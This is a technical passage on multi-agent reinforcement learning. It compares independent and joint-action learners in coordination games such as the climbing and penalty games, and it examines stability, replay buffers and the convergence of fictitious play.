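For a game with one state, the claim takes a few lines to check. Suppose that after *N* rounds the peer has played action *o* in *Nₒ* of them. The agent has played *a* in *n* rounds, and in *nₒ* of those the peer played *o*. Let r(a, o) be the average reward for that joint action. An independent learner that averages its rewards holds

Q(a) = Σₒ (nₒ/n) r(a, o)

while a joint-action learner that counts its peer's moves computes

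AV(a) = Σₒ (Nₒ/N) r(a, o)

The two sums contain the same rewards but weight them differently. The independent learner implicitly uses the peer's action frequencies from the rounds in which the learner itself played *a*, while the joint-action learner uses the frequencies from all rounds. If the peer's policy is fixed and doesn't depend on the agent's move, both frequencies approach the peer's true probability of playing *o*, and the two sums converge to the same value. Fulda and Ventura's *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems* gives the general version, in which an agent's value for its own action is the average of its joint-action values, weighted by how likely each joint action is given that the agent takes that action.

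Before the fractions converge, the joint-action learner estimates the value of rarely taken actions more accurately. Suppose the agent has played A 90 times and B 10 times against the peer that plays A 70% of the time. Averaging the rewards for B uses only 10 samples and gives a standard error of about 1.4. A joint-action learner that has seen each combination of actions at least once can use all 100 rounds to estimate the peer's probabilities, which reduces the error to about 0.5.

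Correlated choices can make the pooled counts misleading. If both agents play A for 50 rounds and then both switch to B for 50 rounds, every round is a match. The independent learner estimates a value of 10 for each action. The joint-action learner has counted 50 plays of each action by its peer, so it computes 5 for each, as if the peer chose at random. Neither set of estimates is correct if the peer now always plays B. Claus and Boutilier noted that such correlations often emerge as agents update their beliefs about each other.

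*Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) reached a similar result in economics. It compared reinforcement learning with stochastic fictitious play, which is fictitious play with some randomness in the choice. When the reinforcement learner also experiments, the expected movement of both follows a disturbed form of the same equation, so in many games they behave the same way in the long run. The main identifiable difference was that stochastic fictitious play learned faster.

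### Payoffs from actions not taken

The extra speed has a specific source. When the agent plays A and the peer plays B, an independent learner finds out only that A earned 0. An agent that sees the peer's move and knows the rewards can also work out that B would have earned 10. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, built a learning rule around this difference. Each action *j* has an attraction, a score that determines how often the player chooses it. In every round the score changes as follows:

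Aⱼ(t) = [ φ N(t−1) Aⱼ(t−1) + wⱼ uⱼ(t) ] / N(t), where N(t) = φ(1 − κ) N(t−1) + 1

Here uⱼ(t) is the payoff action *j* earned, or would have earned, against what the peer did in round *t*. The weight wⱼ is 1 for the action the player took and δ for every other action. The decay φ controls how fast old experience fades, and κ controls whether attractions average past payoffs or add them up. N(t) measures how much experience the player has accumulated.

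With δ = 0, the player learns only from payoffs it received, which is reinforcement learning. With δ = 1, φ = 1, κ = 0 and no initial experience, Aⱼ is the average payoff that action *j* would have earned over all past rounds. That equals the expected reward fictitious play computes from its counts, because averaging over rounds and averaging over the peer's action frequencies are the same sum in a different order. So in a one-state game a player can behave exactly like a belief learner without storing any belief. With δ = 0.5 in the example above, the player credits B's attraction with 5, half of what B would have earned.

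Camerer and Ho fitted the rule to three sets of experiments in which people played games, estimating its parameters on part of the data and predicting the rest. Estimates of δ were generally around 0.5. They could mostly reject both pure reinforcement and pure belief learning in favour of the mixture, although belief models did better in some games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Camerer, Ho and Chong later reported that the rule had been fitted to about 40 data sets. It predicted many of them more accurately than either special case did, but reinforcement did equally well in games where the equilibrium requires players to randomise.

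These findings are about how people learn and do not show which value of δ would earn an artificial agent the most. They do show that, to learn from actions it did not take, an agent needs the peer's move and some estimate of the payoffs those actions would have earned. People often do not know those payoffs. *Individual Differences in EWA Learning with Partial Payoff Information* tested three substitutes for the missing payoff: the payoff the player last received from that action, a correct guess, and the average of the payoffs possible given the outcome. All three made the rule's predictions more accurate. A joint-action learner estimates the missing payoffs from its table of joint-action values.

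### When the right average gives the wrong answer

So far the prediction has only helped the agent reach the same average sooner. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, the average itself can be the problem. Both agents receive the same reward, which depends on their joint action. The rows are the agent's actions, and the first three columns are its peer's.

| Agent's action | Peer plays b0 | Peer plays b1 | Peer plays b2 | Average against a random peer | Best case |
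|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 | 11 |
| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 | 7 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 | 6 |

Early in learning, both agents explore almost at random, so each agent's peer plays its three actions about equally often. An independent learner's values approach the averages in the fifth column. So do a joint-action learner's expected values, because its model correctly gives each of the peer's actions a probability of one third. Both kinds of learner avoid a0, although a0 and b0 together give the highest reward in the game.

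In Claus and Boutilier's runs, the two learners started by playing a2 and b2, for a reward of 5. Through occasional exploration, the peer then found that b1 gave 6 against a2 and switched to it. Once the peer played b1 regularly, the agent could get 7 by switching to a1, and the pair stayed at a1 and b1. To reach the joint action with reward 11, both would have to switch at once, because either one switching alone gets −30. Claus and Boutilier proved that under suitably fading exploration both kinds of learner will almost surely reach some equilibrium, a joint action that no agent can improve by changing its own part, but they did not guarantee that it will be the best one.

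A more accurate prediction would not have helped. Against a peer that really does act at random, a2 is the best response. If the peer mixes b0 and b1, a0 is the agent's best choice only when the peer plays b0 more than 77% of the time, and the peer has the mirror-image problem. Both agents would predict each other correctly and still end up with a reward of 7.

The penalty game has two best outcomes, (a0, b0) and (a2, b2), which each pay 10. The joint action (a1, b1) pays 2, (a0, b2) and (a2, b0) pay a penalty *k*, which is zero or negative, and the rest pay 0. Against a random peer, a0 and a2 are each worth (10 + *k*)/3 and a1 is worth 2/3, so a1 looks best whenever *k* is below −8. In 100 trials per setting, Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners reached one of the best outcomes less often as the penalty grew. Claus and Boutilier report the same general pattern for independent learners.

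### Best cases in the joint-action table

The joint-action learner has one piece of information in these games that its expected values throw away. Its table shows the best each action could do, which is 11, 7 and 6 in the climbing game. Claus and Boutilier proposed three ways to use it, all based on MaxQ(a), the highest joint-action value that action *a* has with any action of the peer:

- Optimistic Boltzmann puts MaxQ(a) into the exploration formula in place of the expected value.
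- Weighted optimistic Boltzmann multiplies MaxQ(a) by the agent model's probability that the peer will play the action that goes with it.
- The combined rule uses ρ MaxQ(a) + (1 − ρ) AV(a), a mixture of the best case and the expected value. Claus and Boutilier set ρ to 0.5.

Suppose the penalty is −10 and the agent's model gives the peer's three actions probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. The rules then score the agent's actions as follows:

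| Agent's action | Expected value | Optimistic | Weighted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 0.5 | 10 | 3.5 | 5.25 |
| a1 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.35 |
| a2 | −0.5 | 10 | 3.0 | 4.75 |

The middle action has the highest expected value, although its payoff is mediocre. The optimistic rule ranks a0 and a2 equally, above the middle action. The weighted and combined rules both select a0, because the model predicts that the peer is slightly more likely to play b0 than b2.

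Claus and Boutilier tested the rules on this game with two learning agents. Ordinary Boltzmann exploration sometimes ended at a reward of 10 and sometimes at 2. The optimistic rule did badly. If both agents choose at random between their first and third actions, half of their rounds yield 10 and half yield −10, averaging 0. Weighted exploration and the combined rule both reached a best outcome every time, and the agents received more reward while learning with the combined rule. These were preliminary tests on one small game, and Claus and Boutilier drew few formal conclusions from them.

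The results still separate two things that joint-action learners have and independent learners lack: a table of joint-action values and a prediction of the peer's action. The table shows that a payoff of 10 is available, and the agent needs the prediction only because two joint actions give 10 and it must know which one the peer favours. The climbing game has a single 11, so two optimistic agents would both aim for it without any model of each other. The combined rule with ρ = 0.5 would do worse there, because against a random peer it gives a2 a score of 4.8 and a0 only 2.3. It scores a0 higher only when ρ exceeds two thirds.

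### Optimism without watching the peer

Independent learners can be optimistic too. In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced, each agent keeps values only for its own actions and never lowers them:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max( Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′ᵢ) )

In the climbing game, this agent learns values of 11, 7 and 6, the same best-case payoffs that the joint-action learner finds in its table, without observing its peer's actions.

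A second rule lets the agents settle on the same one of the penalty game's two best outcomes. Each agent changes its policy only when an action improves on the best result it has found so far. Because the agents share one reward, the first 10 is a new best for both in the same round, so each adopts the action it has just played. A later 10 from the other best outcome only equals that result, so neither changes its policy. The agents' shared history coordinates them, as the agent model does in weighted exploration. Lauer and Riedmiller's method provably finds an optimal policy in any deterministic cooperative game.

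Optimistic learning can fail when rewards are random. In one variant of the climbing game, (a1, b1) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a certain 7. An optimistic agent values each action by the highest reward it has received for it, so it values a1 at 14 and prefers it to a0. A joint-action learner keeps a separate average for each pair of actions, so it values (a1, b1) at 7 and still ranks a0 first.

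Other independent learners are only partly optimistic. Hysteretic Q-learning uses a learning rate α when the new evidence is better than the old value and a smaller rate β when it is worse. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, a reward of −30 lowers a value of 11 to 10.6, where ordinary Q-learning would lower it to 6.9. However, the values remain too high. Against the matching-game peer that plays A 70% of the time, the value of A settles around 9.6 and that of B around 8.1, when the true values are 7 and 3. The agent correctly ranks A above B, but it would reject a third action that always gave a reward of 8. Lenient learners ignore low rewards at first and give them more weight the more often they have tried an action. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) presents a version designed to handle random rewards and random state changes as well.

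Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, compared several of these methods in trials where both agents learned. The table gives the percentage of 500 trials in which the agents ended on the best joint action. A dash means the researchers did not run the test.

| Method | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing game, one random reward | Climbing game, all rewards random |
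|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 97 | 16 | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 7 | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |

Recursive FMQ, the most successful method, records how often each action has received its highest reward. It scores the action between its average and maximum reward, closer to the maximum when that frequency is higher. An action that gives a reward of 14 half of the time and 0 otherwise scores 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 14 = 10.5, just under the 11 that a0 scores once the peer reliably matches it. The frequency resembles the probability in Claus and Boutilier's weighted rule, except that the agent estimates it from rewards alone. It is in effect a one-number agent model, and the method's success with it shows that these games require little prediction.

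These scores are somewhat favourable to the independent learners, because Matignon and colleagues tuned exploration for each method and game by trial and error. In the penalty game, changing only how fast exploration faded raised the score of ordinary independent Q-learning from 0% to 97%. Recursive FMQ works only in games with one state. In a small game with several states, a penalty of −100, two equally good plans and a random reward, the best of the other methods found a good plan in 39% of 200 trials. The comparison included no joint-action learners, so it does not show whether they would have done better.

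*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces optimistic independent learning from Lauer and Riedmiller to Ideal Independent Q-learning, a 2022 method by Jiang and Lu. In this method, each agent learns how the state would change if all the agents acted optimally together, and does its Q-learning on those imagined transitions. Like QSIM, it assumes that the other agents will choose well, and does not predict what they will do.

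### Which facts about a peer can change the best response

In the matching game, an agent should play A whether its peer plays A 55% or 95% of the time. An agent model trained to predict moves accurately must give different predictions for these two peers. But the agent's decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below one half, and an independent learner's ranking of A over B is already enough to make that decision.

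Building on this observation, *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) defines two peer policies as strategically equivalent if they have exactly the same set of best responses. This definition sorts a peer's possible policies into classes, and the least an agent must know to act optimally is which class its peer belongs to. In the paper's example, one player chooses A or B and the other chooses C, D or E. Both earn 1 for A with C, A with E, or B with D, and 0 otherwise. The first player needs to know whether the second plays D more than half of the time, less than half, or exactly half, but not how the second divides the rest between C and E.

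Lauffer and colleagues then computed the classes for small versions of the cooking game Overcooked by working backwards from the last step. These calculations involved no learning. The researchers counted only partner policies that form part of an optimal or equilibrium plan, so the results don't cover partners that play badly.

In one layout, two cooks walk around a central island and have to get an onion and a tomato into the same pot. Lauffer and colleagues found a single class for this layout, so a cook needs no advance knowledge of its partner, not even which way it will walk or which vegetable it will fetch. The cook can see the whole kitchen and adjust as its partner moves. In a second layout, only one cook can use the best tile, and there are two classes, one for each cook that might get there first.

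The third case shows the effect of partial observability. The onion must go into the pot exactly one step after the tomato. When the cooks can see each other, there are two classes, depending on who takes which vegetable. When the pot blocks their view, there are six, because the cooks must also have settled in advance whether the tomato goes in at step 4, 5 or 6.

Lauffer and colleagues conclude that in Overcooked an agent needs to know something about its partner only when both must choose at the same moment between good but incompatible plans. They consider such moments rare in the game. This agrees with Tessera and colleagues' later finding that memory did not reliably raise returns in any of the 16 Overcooked layouts they tested. The penalty game is a small example of the same situation, and Claus and Boutilier's agents gained there from weighting the best cases by a prediction.

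A value function can still lack information about differences between partners in the same class. The same response may be best with two partners but earn different rewards, and an agent deciding whether to join a partner at all would need to distinguish the two partners. Lauffer and colleagues define finer classes for this purpose, in which equivalent policies must also give the same return.

### Joint values with an uninformed belief

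If joint-action values are useful mainly when combined with a prediction, an agent that has the values but no prediction should gain little. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) comes close to testing this. Two predators hunted two prey on a grid, and all four agents were learning. Under independent Q-learning, each agent kept a table for its own five actions. Under central Q-learning, each team kept one table for its 25 joint actions, and each member averaged that table over its partner's five possible actions, with a fixed weight of one fifth on each.

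This averaging rule computes the expected action value under a fixed belief. In the matching game, it would give A and B a value of 5 each even against a peer that plays A 70% of the time. The independent learner's averages track what its peer does, so in this respect it has more information than the agent with the larger table.

After 200,000 training episodes per condition, with ten seeds, the independent learners outperformed central Q-learning for both predators and prey on 5×5 and 8×8 grids. Central Q-learning's predators took up to 18 steps longer to make their captures, and its prey survived up to 24 fewer steps. The differences were statistically significant in all 24 comparisons on the larger grid and in 22 of 24 on the smaller one. Both the averaging and the team's summed reward, on which the central learners also trained, contributed to the loss. In one setting on the small grid,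 giving independent learners the summed reward lengthened episodes by 3.3 steps, and moving to the joint table added another 4.3.

Atif and Atif also let both predators carry out the best joint action in their table, so that neither had to guess what the other would do. On the small grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the larger grid, it made predators 6 to 15% slower than the averaging rule did. In 80 to 94% of the states they visited there, the predators had never tried the joint action that the table ranked best. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked better than tried ones. The best case in a joint table is therefore useful only where agents have tried the joint actions.

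The study provides little evidence about tasks that demand cooperation, because one predator could catch prey alone. Such comparisons can also be fragile. On the larger grid, changing how independent learners broke ties between equal values reversed which method won in four of six settings.

### An experiment that would settle it

The earlier tests of joint-action learners had no condition that removed only the prediction, and Atif and Atif tested only an uninformative belief. A cleaner test would train five learners on the same reward, with the same tie-breaking and with exploration tuned separately for each:

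1. An independent learner with ordinary updates.
2. An independent learner with optimistic updates.
3. A joint-action learner with a fixed uniform belief.
4. A joint-action learner with a learned agent model.
5. A joint-action learner that receives its peer's true current policy.

The difference in performance between learners 3 and 4 shows how much the prediction helps, and the difference between 4 and 5 shows how much its errors hurt. Comparing learner 2 with the joint-action learners shows whether seeing the peer's past actions helps when the independent learner is also optimistic. Each joint-action learner should run twice, once acting on expected values and once on Claus and Boutilier's weighted rule. Each learner should be paired with both fixed and learning peers.

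The choice of games matters as much as the choice of learners. Suppose two agents use the weighted rule. In the climbing game, a uniform belief scores a0 at 3.7, a1 at 2.3 and a2 at 2, and the peer's table likewise favours b0, so both agents would find the reward of 11 and a learned model would add nothing. In the penalty game with *k* = −10, a uniform belief leaves each agent indifferent between its first and third actions, for an average reward of 0, while a learned model should bring the pair to 10. If the learned model gave no advantage in the penalty game, or if an optimistic independent learner matched it even when rewards were random, the case for prediction as a source of information would be weak.

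## Which approach is more stable while the other agents keep learning?

"Stable" has three meanings here. Play converges if the agents' policies, or their beliefs about one another, stop changing. Training is consistent if separate runs of the same algorithm end with similar returns. An agent recovers quickly if it finds its new best response soon after a peer changes. These properties can conflict, because the convergence proofs don't cover the settings that give the fastest recovery.

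### Recovery after a peer changes

Suppose the peer in the matching game plays A for 900 rounds and then switches to B permanently. The agent should switch too, and how long that takes depends on how it stores past experience.

A modeller that counts every action gives A a probability of 900/(900 + *n*) after *n* rounds of B. That falls below one half only after 901 rounds. A modeller can instead keep a running average that favours recent rounds:

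p ← p + 0.1 (o − p)

Here *o* is 1 if the peer played A and 0 if it played B. The estimate starts at 1 and loses a tenth of its value each time the peer plays B. After seven such rounds it is 0.48, and the agent switches.

An independent learner with the same step size updates only the action it takes. After 900 rounds it values A at 10 and B at 0. Each time A fails, its value falls by 10% but never reaches 0, so an agent that never explored would play A forever. If the agent explores B once, it earns 10 and B's value rises to 1. A's value drops below 1 after 22 failures, so the switch takes 23 rounds, including the exploratory one. If it explores B twice, the switch takes 18 rounds. An agent that tries B in 5% of rounds therefore needs about 20 rounds to switch.

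The modeller adapts in seven rounds only if it sees the peer's moves and the peer's switch is abrupt and permanent. Most importantly, it must already know the joint-action values, either because it knows the rewards or because it experienced the joint action earlier, perhaps while both agents were still exploring. The peer never played B during the first 900 rounds, so the modeller could not learn in that time that matching on B pays 10. If it still values that joint action at 0, it will predict B correctly after seven rounds but keep playing A, because it expects B to pay no more than A. If it learns joint-action values with a step size of 0.1 and tries B once, it switches after 23 rounds, as the independent learner does.

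This speed also makes the running average noisier. Against a fixed peer that plays A 70% of the time, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it sometimes drops below one half.

A peer that learns may drift instead of jumping. Suppose it moves steadily from always playing A to always playing B over 1,000 rounds, so that B becomes the better choice after round 500. An agent that switched on time would earn about 7,500 points. Ignoring noise, the modeller with the running average switches about 10 rounds late and loses almost nothing. The independent learner switches about 100 rounds late and loses about 100 points, and the modeller with full counts switches 500 rounds late and loses about 2,500. The fastest and slowest agents are both explicit modellers, so how an agent weights old data matters more here than whether it has a separate predictor.

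### Old data in the replay buffer

A neural network that trains on random batches from a replay buffer behaves like the modeller with full counts, because old and new rounds have equal weight. The classifier output with the lowest cross-entropy is an average of the peer's past policies:

π̂(a | s) = Σ wₖ(s) πₖ(a | s)

Here wₖ(s) is the share of stored visits to state *s* that came from the peer's policy *k*. The deep joint-action learner that Albrecht and colleagues tested had a buffer of 100,000 steps. If a peer played A until this buffer was full and then switched to B, the classifier's estimate would take another 50,000 steps to reach one half. An independent learner's values average old rewards in the same way.

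An agent that models its peers can reuse old experience in a way that an independent learner cannot. Each stored step records the state, joint action, reward and next state, and the environment's transition and reward functions do not change when the peers' policies do. Old steps therefore remain valid for learning joint-action values, as long as the agent recomputes the value of the next state with its current agent model. It could train the agent model on the last few thousand steps and the value network on the whole buffer. The textbook's algorithm instead trains both on the same batch. The argument is weaker under partial observability, because what an agent's history implies about the hidden state depends on its peers' policies.

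To reduce outdated data, researchers at first either switched off experience replay or kept only a short buffer of recent steps. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also describes a method in which all agents train on experience from the same moments. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) argued in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that short buffers waste data and threaten stability, and proposed two ways for independent Q-learners to keep the old steps.

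Importance weighting stores the probability with which the peers chose their actions. When the agent later trains on that step, it multiplies the loss by

w = π_now(a₋ᵢ | s) / π_then(a₋ᵢ | s)

If the peer in the matching game has gone from playing A 70% of the time to 20%, stored rounds where it played A get a weight of 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 and rounds where it played B get 0.8/0.3 = 2.67. The weighted average reward for playing A is 0.7 × (0.2/0.7) × 10 = 2, which is the correct current value.

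The importance weights become extreme once exploration fades. If a peer used to play A with probability 0.99 and now plays B with probability 0.99, nearly every stored round has a weight of about 0.01, and the rare rounds where the peer played B have a weight of 99. Foerster and colleagues limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2, which reduces the noise but biases the estimate. The method also needs the peers' true policies, which a simulator can supply during training, and it is only approximate under partial observability.

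Fingerprints build on hyper Q-learning, a 2003 method in which an agent's value function takes an estimate of its peers' policies as an input. This makes the problem stationary again, but a neural network policy has too many parameters to use as an input. Foerster and colleagues noticed that the agent only has to handle the policies its peers had when the data in the buffer was collected. These policies form a single path, so the agent needs to know only how far along it a stored step lies. The fingerprint is therefore two numbers, the training iteration and the exploration rate, which the agent receives with each observation. In the matching game, the network could use them to learn that A was worth 10 before round 900 and nothing afterwards.

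The experiments used battles in the original StarCraft, with three marines against three and five against five. The teammates learned together for 2,500 episodes, while the game's AI controlled the enemies. Agents without replay did poorly, and plain replay beat them in every setting even though its data was outdated. In networks without memory, importance weights did slightly better than plain replay, and fingerprints did much better. Combining the two brought no further gain.

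Fingerprints helped less when the networks were recurrent, and in the three-against-three battles neither method helped. Foerster and colleagues explain that an agent with memory can see its allies moving at random and infer that the experience dates from early training. A linear model could predict the exploration rate fairly well from the recurrent network's hidden state, even when the network received no fingerprint. The implicit learner had picked up information about its peers' stage of learning without being trained to predict it.

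A fingerprint shows when the data was collected but not how the peer behaves, which may be why adding its two inputs barely improved the plain Q-network in Hong and colleagues' soccer test with a learning teammate.

More recent work has often avoided the problem by not using a replay buffer. Independent PPO learns from fresh experience and then discards it. Its clipping also slows policy changes, so each agent sees the others' policies change less between updates. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggested that robustness to some forms of non-stationarity might explain independent PPO's strong StarCraft results.

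### Variation between training runs

Prediction was more stable in several comparisons. The textbook's joint-action learners and its agents with learned embeddings varied less between runs than the alternatives. He and colleagues' opponent network also had smaller variance than a plain Q-network, but its opponents did not learn. In the 2026 prisoner's dilemma experiments with learning peers, agents that predicted their own observations cooperated more reliably than purely implicit ones.

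Most of these results are weak evidence about variation because spread is hard to measure from a few runs. With five seeds per method and roughly normal returns, one method's standard deviation must be about three times the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With 50 runs, a standard deviation about a third larger is enough. The textbook's small tabular foraging test used 50 runs, so it is better evidence about variation than its deep-learning tests, which used five. The agents in these comparisons also differ in ways other than prediction.

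### Where fictitious play converges

Convergence theory studies whether agents reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, possibly randomised, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. For explicit modelling, the central results concern fictitious play, in which each player wrongly treats its opponent's policy as fixed. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) reviews these results. The players' beliefs converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in games where all players have identical payoffs. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) lists further classes of games with this property, including most games in which one of two players has only two actions.

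Agents can play badly even when their beliefs converge. Suppose two agents in the matching game both use fictitious play, and one starts with half a count for A and the other with half a count for B. They first play A and B and miss each other. Each then expects the other to repeat its move, so both switch and miss again. This continues forever. Their beliefs converge to 50% for each action, which is an equilibrium of the game, but they earn nothing. A little random exploration would break the pattern, as it did for Claus and Boutilier's agents.

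Fictitious play can also converge very slowly. Theorists measure progress in a zero-sum game by the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to a best response against the other's average play. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t over *t* rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game in which the result doesn't depend on how players break ties. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no single polynomial rate holds for all zero-sum games. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k). In the game with 20 actions (k = 4), cutting the gap to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. *Exponential Lower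 Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) gives a game in which fictitious play needs exponentially many rounds even though all players receive the same payoff.

Moon proved that in some zero-sum games, a player who starts with no prior beliefs approaches the set of equilibrium policies but keeps moving within it. In one such game, any policy that plays the first of two actions between 25% and 75% of the time is an equilibrium policy.

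### Shapley's cycle

Outside these classes, fictitious play can fail to converge at all. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits the first example to a game with three actions per player that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. The usual version is rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1, while a loss or a tie earns 0. The game is not zero-sum, because a tie leaves both players with nothing. Each player's best response is the action that beats the opponent's most frequent move so far. If the agent opens with rock, its peer opens with paper, and both keep their current action when two are equally good, they play as follows:

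| Rounds | Agent | Peer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | peer |
| 2–3 | scissors | paper | agent |
| 4–7 | scissors | rock | peer |
| 8–14 | paper | rock | agent |
| 15–26 | paper | scissors | peer |
| 27–45 | rock | scissors | agent |
| 46–74 | rock | paper | peer |

Each run lasts about one and a half times as long as the one before, because the players need more new observations to outweigh a longer history. Their beliefs keep cycling and never approach the equilibrium, in which both players choose each action a third of the time.

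Both players earn more in the cycle than they would at the equilibrium. One player or the other wins each round, so in the long run each averages between about 0.4 and 0.6 a round, compared with 1/3 at the equilibrium. Agents that fail to converge can therefore still earn good returns.

### Games with many states

In a stochastic game, the agents' joint-action values change as they learn, which changes the game they face in each state. The usual solution is to update beliefs about peers quickly and values slowly, so that beliefs have time to settle as if the values were fixed. *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) proved that this method converges in two-player zero-sum stochastic games if the agents keep visiting every state. *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics* (Baudin and Laraki, 2021) proved that a related procedure converges in stochastic games with identical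 payoffs.

Independent learners have similar guarantees, but not with the plain Q-learning update, which Ozdaglar and colleagues say is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium even in zero-sum games with one state. In 2005, David Leslie and Edmund Collins modified the update. Their agents choose actions with Boltzmann probabilities, and each agent divides its step size by the probability of the action it took, so that the values of rare actions do not lag behind. This rule converges close to an equilibrium in two-player, one-state games that are zero-sum or have identical payoffs, provided the estimates stay bounded. The division would also help in the recovery example. If the agent tries B in 5% of rounds, its step size for B rises from 0.1 to 2, which a cap reduces to 1. One successful B would then set B's value to 10, and the agent would switch to B at once.

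A 2021 extension covers two-player zero-sum stochastic games, even for agents that do not know they have an opponent. Its guarantee is loose. With two actions each and a discount factor of 0.9, the permitted error in the values is at least 290 times the temperature of the Boltzmann formula, or about 3 at a temperature of 0.01. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) covers both kinds of game with one algorithm for independent learners. Each agent has a fast estimate of its action values, a policy that changes more slowly and a state-value estimate that changes more slowly still. The remaining error is proportional to the exploration rate.

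Both approaches have proofs for roughly the same games, and the proofs for independent learners do not require them to observe their peers' actions. These proofs cover tables of values, not neural networks, and most require step sizes that shrink towards zero. That rules out the constant step of 0.1 that let a modeller recover in seven rounds. A step size of 1/(c + 1)^0.6 after *c* visits to a state would meet the conditions for two-speed fictitious play, but recovery after 900 rounds would then take about 40 rounds.

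Guarantees are much weaker when agents' interests are neither identical nor opposed. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) study coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker goal than Nash equilibrium. It is a probability distribution over joint policies from which no agent would gain by committing in advance to a different policy. Assuming a conjecture from complexity theory, they prove that independent learners cannot approximate it accurately in polynomial time. They also give what appears to be the first algorithm for independent learners that reaches it in less than exponential time in discounted games of this kind. For episodes of *H* steps, its error shrinks like T^(−3/(3H+1)) over *T* episodes, so with ten steps, halving the error takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. In the faster methods they discuss, agents coordinate,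 for example through shared random numbers, rather than predict one another.

### Policies that have to be random

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. A joint-action learner with a perfect model of a peer that plays this way computes an expected value of 0 for all three actions. It then picks one of them, because some single action is always a best response to a predicted policy. Fictitious play's long-run frequencies match the equilibrium in this game, but the counts of the peer's past actions determine each move, so the peer can still predict and exploit the learner.

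Boltzmann choice makes the agent random but only partly fixes the problem. At a randomised equilibrium, all the actions an agent mixes have the same value, so Boltzmann choice gives them equal probabilities, even if the equilibrium requires 70% and 30%. The agents end up at a nearby point where the values differ just enough to produce the probabilities they use. Independent Q-learners have the same limitation because they also choose by comparing values. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO can represent any mixture, but learning may not find the right one. The limitation does no harm in fully cooperative games with a shared view of the state, since some deterministic joint policy is always optimal.

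### When each agent predicts the other

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that in some games, players who maximise their expected return given their predictions cannot both learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. One such game is matching pennies, a version of the matching game with opposed interests, in which the agent earns 10 if the actions match and its peer earns 10 if they differ. The proof assumes that a small random amount shifts the payoffs once, before play begins, and that each player knows only its own payoffs.

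Each player's response makes the other's prediction wrong. If the agent correctly predicts that its peer will play A 70% of the time, it plays A every time. A peer that predicts this plays B every time, so the 70% is wrong. Both predictions can be right only if both players randomise, and a player that maximises its return randomises only when its actions have exactly the same expected return. If the agent's reward for matching on A is 10.1 instead of 10, its peer must play A with probability 10/20.1, or 0.4975, to keep the agent indifferent. But the peer does not know about the extra 0.1 and has no reason of its own to choose that probability.

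Four of the theorem's assumptions matter for reinforcement learning: the players optimise perfectly, they are unsure of each other's payoffs, they learn about each other only from observed actions, and the game has no equilibrium in fixed actions. Agents that explore or change their policies gradually violate the first assumption. The last excludes most cooperative tasks, including the matching game. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about foragers lifting an item together, but it is a reason to doubt that classifiers will become accurate between well-trained opponents. In 2006, Foster and Young showed that a rule called regret testing brings play close to equilibrium most of the time in any finite two-player game, although its players never observe the opponent's actions. The rule is slow and relies on random search.

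Even without private payoffs, agents that model each other face a regress. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes it as a hierarchy of beliefs, in which an agent must predict what its peer will do, what its peer thinks the agent will do, and so on. In matching pennies, an agent that is rewarded for matching plays A if it expects A. A peer that anticipates this plays B, an agent that anticipates that also plays B, and a peer that anticipates that plays A again, which restarts the cycle. In the ordinary matching game, the regress stops immediately because both agents want to play A once either expects it. Fictitious play avoids the regress by treating the peer's behaviour as a fixed distribution, but it can cycle for the same reason.

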